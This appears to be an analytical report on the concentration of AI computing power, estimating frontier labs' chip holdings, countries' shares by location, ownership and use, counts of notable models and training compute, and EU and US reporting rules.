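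Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, is a more reassuring test. Epoch AI estimates that its Indiana campus had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e, and that a site in Mississippi probably gave Anthropic another 200,000 H100e. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, so a total of over a million is believable. But this evidence is not fully independent, because Epoch AI also used Rainier to choose the 52 per cent. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), Rainier was also the basis for an earlier mistake, the Trainium2 count that Epoch AI had to cut sharply in March 2026.

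### Splitting Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 69 per cent of this was up and running, or 3.42 million, because Google was buying fast and new chips take time to install. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. Some of the cloud half still counts as DeepMind's, since businesses use DeepMind's Gemini models through Google Cloud. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's part of the cloud half at 35 per cent and its part of the internal half at 57 per cent:

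$$0.50 \times 0.35 + 0.50 \times 0.57 = 0.46$$

That gives DeepMind 1.58 million H100e. The 35 per cent is based on a comparison with Anthropic, which sells more AI to businesses than Google does and probably had less than a million H100e for inference. The cloud half of Google's compute was between 1.6 and 2 million H100e, so Gemini's business customers probably needed less than half of that.

The main evidence on the internal half is an item in the accounts of Google's parent company that consists mostly of shared AI research. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025, close to OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took 40 per cent of all Google's compute. That estimate is hard to reconcile with half of the compute going to the cloud, because only 10 per cent would remain for search, advertising and every consumer use of Gemini. Epoch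 AI acknowledges "significant guesswork" here, and its interval for DeepMind's share of Google's whole fleet is 32 to 67 per cent.

Meta owned 2.31 million H100e, of which perhaps 1.72 million were running. Meta used some of these to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram, and two sets of analysts estimate that its frontier laboratory used around half. Meta said early in 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but capital spending covers more than AI chips, so this does not show how the chips were divided. Epoch AI attributes 52 per cent of the running chips to the laboratory and adds about 90,000 H100e of rented compute, for a total of just under a million.

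SpaceXAI's compute is the easiest to estimate, since most of its chips were in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, and SpaceX has disclosed a lot about them. The two sites had about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI had perhaps 60,000 more elsewhere. Epoch AI's announcement gives a total of 615,000, but its methodology page gives 635,000 because it allows for a one-in-three chance that part of the next phase of Colossus 2 was already running.

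### The five laboratories compared

The medians and intervals in the table are from Epoch AI. The last column uses an estimate of 16 million H100e running worldwide, from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Laboratory | Median, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90 per cent interval | Share of the five | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 28.4% | 10.9% |
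| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 10.0% | 3.8% |

The ranking of OpenAI above DeepMind could easily be wrong. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, there is about a six in ten chance that OpenAI used more compute than DeepMind, and about a two in three chance that Anthropic used more than Meta's laboratory. SpaceXAI's fifth place is much more certain. Its interval doesn't overlap with Anthropic's, and the chance that it used more compute than Meta's laboratory is well under one in ten.

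The intervals for OpenAI and Anthropic overlap, and on their own they imply about a 90 per cent chance that OpenAI uses more compute. Epoch AI is more confident and considers Anthropic "almost certainly well behind". This seems right, since OpenAI had also raised about 50 per cent more money than Anthropic in 2025.

The gap in research compute was probably smaller. OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and inference in 2025, which would leave about 870,000 H100e for research and training. Downing reports that in the first half of 2026 most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and development and less than a third went to serving customers. If research already took two-thirds of its compute at the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 800,000 H100e for research.

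### Two answers from the same medians

Among the five laboratories alone, the HHI is

$$28.4^2 + 25.8^2 + 19.4^2 + 16.3^2 + 10.0^2 \approx 2{,}200$$

and the effective number is 4.5. This is above the 1,800 mark, as the score for any list of five must be. A score of 2,200 mostly shows that the five are fairly equal. If two more developers the size of SpaceXAI joined the list, the index would drop to about 1,680. Epoch AI covers only American developers so far, and Epoch AI knows little about the in-house efforts of Microsoft and Amazon, so a longer list is quite possible.

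The intervals affect the index less than the choice of list does. Moving DeepMind from one end of its interval to the other, with the other four labs at their medians, keeps the index between 2,200 and 2,450. The lowest index possible within all five intervals is about 2,060. The highest is about 2,800, but that would take an unlikely combination of errors, with DeepMind at the top of its interval and the other four at the bottom of theirs.

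The same five laboratories hold 38 per cent of the world's running compute and add only about 325 points to its HHI. Epoch AI gets the world total of 16 million by assuming that chips start running one quarter after they are sold. A delay of two quarters would cut the total to 12 million. It would also cut the estimates for Google and Meta, so the five would still hold less than half, about 47 per cent.

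The index of 325 is a lower bound because it assumes that the users of the other 62 per cent are all tiny. If none of them is bigger than OpenAI, they can add at most about 670 points, which keeps the index below 1,000. Adding Google's and Meta's other internal uses to their laboratories' figures raises the lower bound only to about 525. The index for ownership is probably between 1,150 and 1,450, so AI compute as a whole is probably less concentrated by user than by owner. This is to be expected, because the biggest owners rent out so much of their compute.

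### Renting from rivals

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, which has a competing laboratory of its own. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). By October, further deals had brought Anthropic's access to SpaceX compute to up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

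Moving 280,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the table above would raise the HHI among the five by about 130 points. But SpaceX was also building quickly, and Epoch AI estimates that its laboratory still had around 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026, more than before the deal. Google has also agreed to rent 110,000 SpaceX chips starting in October 2026.

The Colossus capacity is less secure than its size suggests, because the notice period would let SpaceX take it back within three months. Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its investors, customers and competitors. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that, because of these roles, the suppliers could put their own compute needs first and could learn about Anthropic's business from what it rents.

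Anthropic has begun to reduce this dependence by leasing equipment for data centres that other companies will run on its behalf, but for now it still rents its capacity. At the end of June 2026, it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), and the capacity is on other companies' balance sheets.

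### Whether the leaders' share is growing

Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic would take a growing part of the world's compute. OpenAI's computing power had roughly quadrupled in each of the previous two years, while the world's tripled in 2025. Suppose that the two companies together start with 20 per cent and keep growing a third faster than the total. After $t$ years their share is

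$$20\% \times \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

which doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 per cent in five. Split equally, 80 per cent would mean 3,200 points on the HHI from two companies alone, against about 175 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calls the illustration naive, and the growth would have to slow as the two companies ran out of other people's compute to take over. From then on they could grow only as fast as the world makes chips.

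Data from later in 2026 mostly fit the argument. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, while the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At a constant price per H100e, Anthropic's share of the world's compute would grow by about 54 per cent a year and OpenAI's by about 15 per cent. But better chips usually lower the price, so a dollar buys roughly 30 per cent more compute each year.

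Rental prices, however, rose by around 30 per cent in the early months of 2026. Google's deal with SpaceX costs $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100e, or $4.50 an hour each, more than twice what OpenAI seems to have paid in 2025. OpenAI's share would stop growing if its average price rose by 15 per cent a year, so the evidence that it is still growing is fairly weak. Its older contracts probably protect it from much of the increase, though. Anthropic's share would stop growing only if its average price rose by more than half, so the evidence for its growth is stronger.

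Anthropic is also catching up with OpenAI. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion in 2026. The two companies' ranking at the end of 2025 may therefore soon change.

Neither company plans to slow down. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that its future compute bill would be about $600 billion, and by July its estimate had risen to $856 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). Both companies need outside capital to build on this scale, but Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

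## Which countries hold the computing capacity

American companies own most of the world's AI chips, but a company can install its chips in one country and rent them to customers in another. A country's share of the world's compute may therefore mean the chips within its borders, the chips its companies own or the chips its companies use. Location is the easiest of these to check from outside, because a large AI data centre is hard to hide.

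### Finding a data centre and estimating its size

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers build a database of large AI data centres. They learn about a site from company announcements, news reports or permits, then study satellite images of it. Outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Permits can also show the generators' capacity and the owner's name.

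The cooling equipment gives an estimate of power, since the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans. Then

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

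where IT power is what the computing equipment draws, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling for seven towers with two fans each. The water flow stated in a permit converts to almost the same figure.

To convert a building's power capacity into a number of chips, Epoch AI infers which chips the owner was buying a quarter before the building opened, then uses much the same method as it does for OpenAI. It thinks four in five of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but mistaking the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. The model once gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

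Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Builders began clearing land in October 2023. In June 2025 an image showed coloured streaks on some of Building 1's fans, a sign that the blades were turning, so Epoch AI counted the building as running. In March 2026 Building 4 had cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count it until May. By August the campus had 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100 equivalents.

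Google's Omaha site has 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*. That is 840 H100e per megawatt, compared with 476 at Horinger, where Huawei uses its own less efficient chips. If the two sites are typical, comparing the countries by megawatts would overstate China's computing capacity by about three-quarters.

Adding up the sites in Epoch AI's database by country would not give a reliable estimate of each country's share of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute in December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the listed sites are American, permits are harder to find in many other countries, and Epoch AI deliberately accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States.

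### How uneven coverage changes the split

Many published national shares come from an older dataset, which Pilz and colleagues (2025) compiled for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. It covers about 500 systems that began running from 2019 onwards. Each used chips suited to AI and had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the largest system known at the time it started running. In March 2025 the United States hosted around 75 per cent of the recorded performance and China around 15 per cent.

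The dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. The split is right if that coverage was the same everywhere. Suppose instead that the researchers found Chinese systems at a fraction $r$ of the rate at which they found everyone else's. China's true share would be

$$\frac{15/r}{85 + 15/r}$$

When $r$ is one half, China's share is 26 per cent and the United States' is 65 per cent. When $r$ is 2, the shares are 8 and 81 per cent. The recorded totals don't show which case is closer to the truth. Pilz and colleagues had the same difficulty with changes over time. China's recorded share doubled to about 40 per cent between 2019 and the start of 2022, but they could not tell whether the rise was real or came from patchy data.

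A research note from the Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data on such systems, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. That is reasonable for the amount of Chinese compute, but China's share could still be below 15 per cent because the dataset also misses most American compute.

### Following chips through customs

The newest estimate, made by Epoch AI in October 2026, uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where chips ended up, so it does not require finding each site. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. If no other country has more than China, the HHI by country is between about 5,300 and 5,450, equivalent to just under two countries with equal shares. The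 HHI for company ownership of the same kind of chips is no more than about 1,450.

Customs records have their own weaknesses. The Federal Reserve points out that most trade data use broad product codes that mix AI hardware with other goods. An analyst who includes too many codes will therefore count laptops as AI hardware. Two countries can also record different values for the same trade. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the difference, but the records alone cannot prove it.

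Even so, 72 per cent is probably the best available figure for the United States. The data behind it cover far more of the world's chips than the supercomputer dataset does, and their figure for China agrees fairly well with a separate count. Including Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips would add about 3 percentage points to the 5 per cent that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

### Counting buildings

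Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, says that the United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. The insurer Allianz Trade calculates that this is 45 per cent of the world total, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. The count appears to include data centres of every kind, many of which may have no AI chips.

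A count of data centres gives every site the same weight. Project Rainier's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts of IT power in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A 5-megawatt server hall adds just as much to the count, though it would take about 200 of them to match the campus's power. The total also depends on what counts as one data centre. Epoch AI usually treats buildings with a shared owner or operator as a single site if they are less than 10 kilometres apart, whereas a property register might list each building separately.

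Counting cloud regions, which are clusters of large, linked data centres, gives a very different result. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examined nine large cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe, and found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries. The United States had 26 and China had 22, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, so the two countries look almost equal.

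| What the analyst counts | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 45% | under 5% | Stanford HAI, Insurance Business |
| Cloud regions with AI chips | 20% | 17% | Hawkins and colleagues |
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | Pilz and colleagues |
| AI compute by destination, since 2022 | 72% | 10% | Epoch AI |

A Chinese government institute claimed a higher share for China, 26 per cent of the world's computing power in 2024, according to The Star's *Tech war* (2024). That figure covers all computing power, however, and seems to include ordinary servers.

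### China's total

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the compute that Chinese companies bought legally, smuggled in, made in China or rented abroad. The figures run to roughly the end of 2025.

| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
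| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The legal purchases are the most certain, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. They include about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. Together, the H20s add only 224,000 H100e. This figure understates their value for inference, where their fast memory matters more than arithmetic speed.

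Huawei supplied about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Legal imports could therefore change China's total much faster than domestic production. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026. Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. If it did, those chips would add 600,000 H100e, a third of what ChinaTalk counts inside China.

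Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median estimate for smuggling, 660,000 H100e, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It blends two estimates. The first, about 530,000, starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100e went missing or left legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI discounts allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks investigators have found, which could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. The second, about 700,000, multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each sells.

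A single case can change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified only 50 diverted shipments in shipping records, worth $13.4 million in total.

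Compute rented abroad has the widest range in the table, spanning 1.2 million H100e, compared with 1.15 million for smuggling. The rental range is also less reliable. Smuggling has two overlapping published estimates and evidence from court cases. For rentals, ChinaTalk estimated the size of known projects, mainly in Southeast Asia, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered access. All four major American cloud companies declined to say how much of their compute serves Chinese firms.

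ChinaTalk's range for the total runs from the sum of the four estimates' lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. That would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the range is roughly 2.2 to 4 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the needs of China's AI models, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only of the order of magnitude.

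By ChinaTalk's count, the chips inside China are equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s. Chinese official figures offer a rough check on this. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an official total of 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision in June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s. A ChinaTalk reader found a government speech that put the total at 1,590 exaflops by the end of that year, or 1.6 million H100s if that figure also used 16-bit precision. A doubling in six months seems too fast to be growth alone, so officials may have changed what they count.

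China has about 9 per cent of Epoch AI's world total of 20 million H100e by location and 14 per cent by use. The difference is the roughly one million H100e rented abroad, which US policy could now reduce. US rules generally allowed such rentals when Epoch AI published its smuggling estimate in April 2026. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). ChinaTalk's estimate predates the rule.

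People also disagree about whether Chinese developers could train large models on these chips. According to ChinaTalk, the delay in sending signals between countries probably prevents it. One of its readers disagreed and suggested that Chinese limits on exporting user data are a bigger obstacle. The reader seems to be right about the delay, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre.

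### Where chips stand, who owns them and whose law applies

A government has legal authority over data centres on its territory and can also give orders to its own companies about data centres they run elsewhere. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask how much AI compute a country hosts and which countries its owners and chip suppliers come from. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify as sovereign if the test is hosting compute in data centres that domestic companies operate. The census leaves out smaller local cloud companies, so some other countries may be less dependent on foreign providers than they appear.

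The American share of the world's AI compute is larger when measured by operator than by location, and larger still when measured by chip designer. The United States hosts about 72 per cent of the compute. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, found that American companies operate 48 per cent of them by investment value. If the same proportion holds for chips, American companies run between 80 and 85 per cent of the world's AI compute, depending on whether China's chips are left out of the calculation. Chinese companies made less than 5 per cent of the world's compute, and American companies designed nearly all the rest. However, Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

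These percentages measure legal reach, which may not amount to control. Liu and Turobov (2026) make this point about the whole supply chain in *AI supply chain country report*. They recorded nine positions held by Swiss companies, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. In Vietnam the pattern is reversed, with four activities on its territory and one held by its firms. Having a headquarters or a factory in a country is not enough to show that its government has control.

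Several governments can have some control over the same chips. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, through the American company Oracle. Malaysia has authority over the site, the United States over Oracle and the export of the chips, and China over ByteDance. The cluster is counted as Malaysian by location, American by owner, and Chinese by user, as in ChinaTalk's count.

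## Counting training runs: research databases and official registers

Estimates of chip stocks show how much a developer or country could train. To see who actually trains large models, an analyst can count the models and estimate how many FLOP were used to train each one. Most widely quoted counts come from Epoch AI's model database, which has more than 3,700 entries going back to 1950. Several governments have also ordered developers of large models to report to them, but the public learns very little from these reports.

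### What makes a model notable

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* gives the rules. A model can enter the database only if reliable documentation shows that it exists and that someone trained it. Epoch AI then labels it notable if it meets at least one of these tests:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
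- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time, usually on a recognised benchmark
- historical significance
- staff judgement that it is as notable as models that meet the other tests

A notable model can be small. The weather forecaster GraphCast is in the database because it beat other forecasting models, and it counts as much as GPT-4 in a tally of models. The cost test also gets stricter over time. If the most expensive model so far had cost $500 million, a new one would have to cost $5 million to qualify on cost alone.

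Epoch AI defines some terms differently across its pages. Its FAQ still gives the citation threshold as 1,000. *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines the database's "frontier" subset as models that were in the top ten by training compute when they were released, while Epoch AI's *Records* uses the top five.

### Three ways to estimate training compute

The first method needs only the size of the model and the amount of data. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, the total is therefore

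$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Meta disclosed both numbers for Llama 2-70B, an open-weight model it released in 2023. The model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it once through 2 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, $N$ is the number used, since the total would overstate the compute.

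The second method multiplies the time that chips spent on training by their speed. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which can theoretically perform about $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. Epoch AI assumes that training achieved 40 per cent of this speed:

$$1{,}720{,}320 \times 3{,}600 \times (3.12 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.40 \approx 7.7 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

The two answers differ by about 9 per cent. The second is less reliable because it assumes 40 per cent utilisation, while large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent. That range alone gives estimates from 5.8 to $9.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. In *Estimation*, Epoch AI therefore prefers the first method when a developer has disclosed enough to use it.

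The third method estimates training compute for models whose developers disclose almost nothing. Epoch AI takes models whose compute is known and fits a curve of score against training compute for each benchmark. It then uses each curve to find the compute that matches the other model's score, and takes the median of these estimates.

To test this, Epoch AI hid the known compute of several models and tried to recover it from their scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with $7.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, but Epoch's estimate from its scores was $1.5 \times 10^{25}$, which would have put it over the EU's legal threshold of $10^{25}$. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

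Epoch AI doesn't use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models. These models do a lot of extra computation while answering, so a high score may be due as much to that as to training. Estimates from benchmark scores also can't be used to test whether more compute makes a model more capable, because they assume that it does.

Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each entry. "Confident" means a 90 per cent chance that the true value is within a factor of three of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of ten, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. Its example of a speculative estimate is GPT-4, which it put at $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP based on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. The range for GPT-4 therefore runs from about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, far below the EU threshold, to about $6.5 \times 10^{26}$, well above the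 $10^{26}$ threshold in American laws.

It is also unclear whether the compute figures include fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. *Estimation* puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column, but *Records* defines training compute as the total for initial training and fine-tuning. The difference could be large for models that developers fine-tune extensively.

### Why one count has America ahead and another has China

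Stanford HAI worked from a copy of the database dated 12 February 2026, which listed 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them. Universities made only one on their own and five with companies, and the other two came from elsewhere. OpenAI had 19 models, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5. By country, the United States had 50, China 30 and South Korea 5.

These counts give an HHI of about 890 by developer, roughly what 11 developers with equal shares would produce, and about 3,800 by country. The shares are slightly too high because a joint model counts once for each organisation, and once for each country where an author's institution is based. Tsinghua University, for example, is credited with four models in a year when universities made only one on their own.

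Akimitsu also used Epoch AI's data but counted 164 "frontier models" from 2025, of which 79 were Chinese and 68 American. The developer index was about 490.

The 164 are almost certainly what Epoch AI calls large-scale models, those trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP. Akimitsu's yearly counts from 2022 to July 2026 add up to 506, which is close to the 521 models that Epoch AI flags as being, or possibly being, above that threshold. A few of the 521 are from before 2022. The 164 cannot be Epoch AI's frontier subset, which has only 138 models for all years under the top-five definition.

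That threshold is low for measuring the frontier. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* puts the cost of such a training run at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which many companies can afford. Llama 2-70B reached eight times the threshold in 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 reached 4,600 times the threshold in 2025.

A low threshold includes many mid-sized models, a lot of them Chinese. Epoch AI also searched specifically for Chinese models, using Chinese leaderboards and non-English media. In its summary of the large-scale set, Epoch AI still describes over half of the models as American and a quarter as Chinese, but the accompanying figures, which run to September 2025, imply about 169 Chinese models and 151 American ones.

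The count for a given year also depends on when it is taken. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) credited the United States with 40 notable models in 2024 and China with 15. A year later, Stanford HAI reported 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025 and described both figures as declines. By then, the 2024 counts must have risen above 50 and 30, which means China's had more than doubled.

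Epoch AI usually adds prominent models to its database within days, but less prominent ones can take months. The apparent fall in notable models in 2025, from 98 to 95 in Stanford HAI's breakdown by type of access, is therefore weak evidence that developers released fewer. Later additions could easily reverse the fall.

Akimitsu's partial count for 2026 is even less reliable because it includes only 23 models up to July. Its index by country is 5,539, which would fit a split of 16, 6 and 1 models among three countries. Moving two models from the first country to the second would lower the index by about 600 points.

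### Counting only the largest models

Epoch AI has a separate list of models that it believes used at least $10^{25}$ FLOP. By mid-2025 the list had 33 models. OpenAI had made 8, Google 6 and Anthropic 5, and no other developer had made more than 2. American companies made 26 of the 33 and Chinese companies made 4.

The table compares this list with the two counts for 2025. All the indices except Akimitsu's index by developer are calculated from the published counts.

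| Set of models | Number | American | Chinese | HHI by developer | HHI by country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akimitsu, 2025, probably above $10^{23}$ FLOP | 164 | 41% | 48% | 490 | 4,040 |
| Stanford HAI, notable, 2025 | 95 | 53% | 32% | 890 | 3,800 |
| Epoch AI, above $10^{25}$ FLOP, up to mid-2025 | 33 | 79% | 12% | 1,370 | 6,400 |

The first two indices by country are close, even though China leads in one count and the United States in the other. An HHI measures how unequal the shares are, regardless of which country has the largest.

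Concentration among developers rises from one row to the next. Part of the rise is an effect of small numbers, since 33 models cannot be spread across as many developers as 164 can. One way to remove this effect is to calculate the probability that two different models, picked at random, have the same developer. On the 10,000-point scale, that probability is about 430, 800 and 1,100 for the three sets. Concentration still rises, as expected, since far fewer companies can pay for the largest training runs.

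The American lead among the largest models also looks real, but its size is uncertain. Epoch AI identified another 22 models that were probably trained with less than $10^{25}$ FLOP but may have used more. If all 22 exceeded that threshold and none was American, the American share would fall from 79 to 47 per cent.

None of these counts is a good substitute for measuring compute. A developer that frequently releases models gets more entries, although Epoch AI prefers to list only the version that used the most compute when several are closely related. Meta had three notable models in 2025 and OpenAI had 19, yet at the end of that year Meta's frontier laboratory was using more than half as much compute as OpenAI.

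### How secrecy distorts the counts

Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code. Without these details, Epoch AI often has only benchmark scores and whatever is known about the developer's hardware. The database has a training compute figure for 38 per cent of its models.

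The missing figures are concentrated among a few developers. Epoch AI labels nine of the 33 estimates above $10^{25}$ FLOP as high-precision, but none of those nine is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which together developed 19 of the 33 models. All eight models without a numerical estimate are from OpenAI or Google.

Weighting the list by compute would therefore give a badly distorted answer. The available estimates add up to about $1.24 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, and Grok-3 alone accounts for 37 per cent of this. xAI would appear to be by far the largest trainer of models, with 39 per cent, while OpenAI and Google together would have only 17 per cent. The gap is mostly because xAI's compute is easier to estimate.

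Secrecy probably also inflates China's share of the models above $10^{23}$ FLOP. Many Chinese developers publish their models along with parameter and token counts, so all their qualifying models can be included. A smaller model from a closed American laboratory may be left out because nobody can show that it passed the threshold. Stanford HAI's count of notable models is less exposed to this bias because it doesn't require a compute estimate.

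Models that a company trains only for its own use and does not announce are missing from public counts. They have no public users, published benchmark scores or documentation that would meet Epoch AI's first rule. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was on the list while in training only because Meta had announced it. If the leading laboratories keep their strongest models internal for longer, public counts will increasingly describe weaker models.

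Failed runs and most experiments are missing for the same reason. The database therefore counts only disclosed models, which may account for a small part of all training.

### The EU's notification duty

Laws can require companies to report figures that they won't volunteer. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Since August 2025, providers have had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting this threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a provider can argue that a model above it does not.

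The notifications are confidential, so there is no public tally by company. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. This list would be the closest official equivalent of Epoch AI's count of 33. It should be more accurate, because developers know how much compute they used and don't have to infer it from test scores.

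The Act does not require the list to show each model's compute. Analysts could count models by developer and country, but they might be unable to tell a model trained with just over $10^{25}$ FLOP from one trained with a hundred times more. The Act covers models offered on the EU market, so a Chinese model available only in China would be absent. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

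### The American order and the state laws

The United States briefly had a reporting rule that could have produced much better data. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations. The threshold was $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

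The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. It applied to clusters with a theoretical speed above $10^{20}$ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. The reports went to the government, not the public. Epoch AI now has to estimate the same figures from satellite images and company accounts.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed $10^{26}$ FLOP, came out the following month. So perhaps no company released a model above the main threshold while the order was in force. But the order also covered planned and ongoing training, so it may have applied to Grok-3 before it was revoked.

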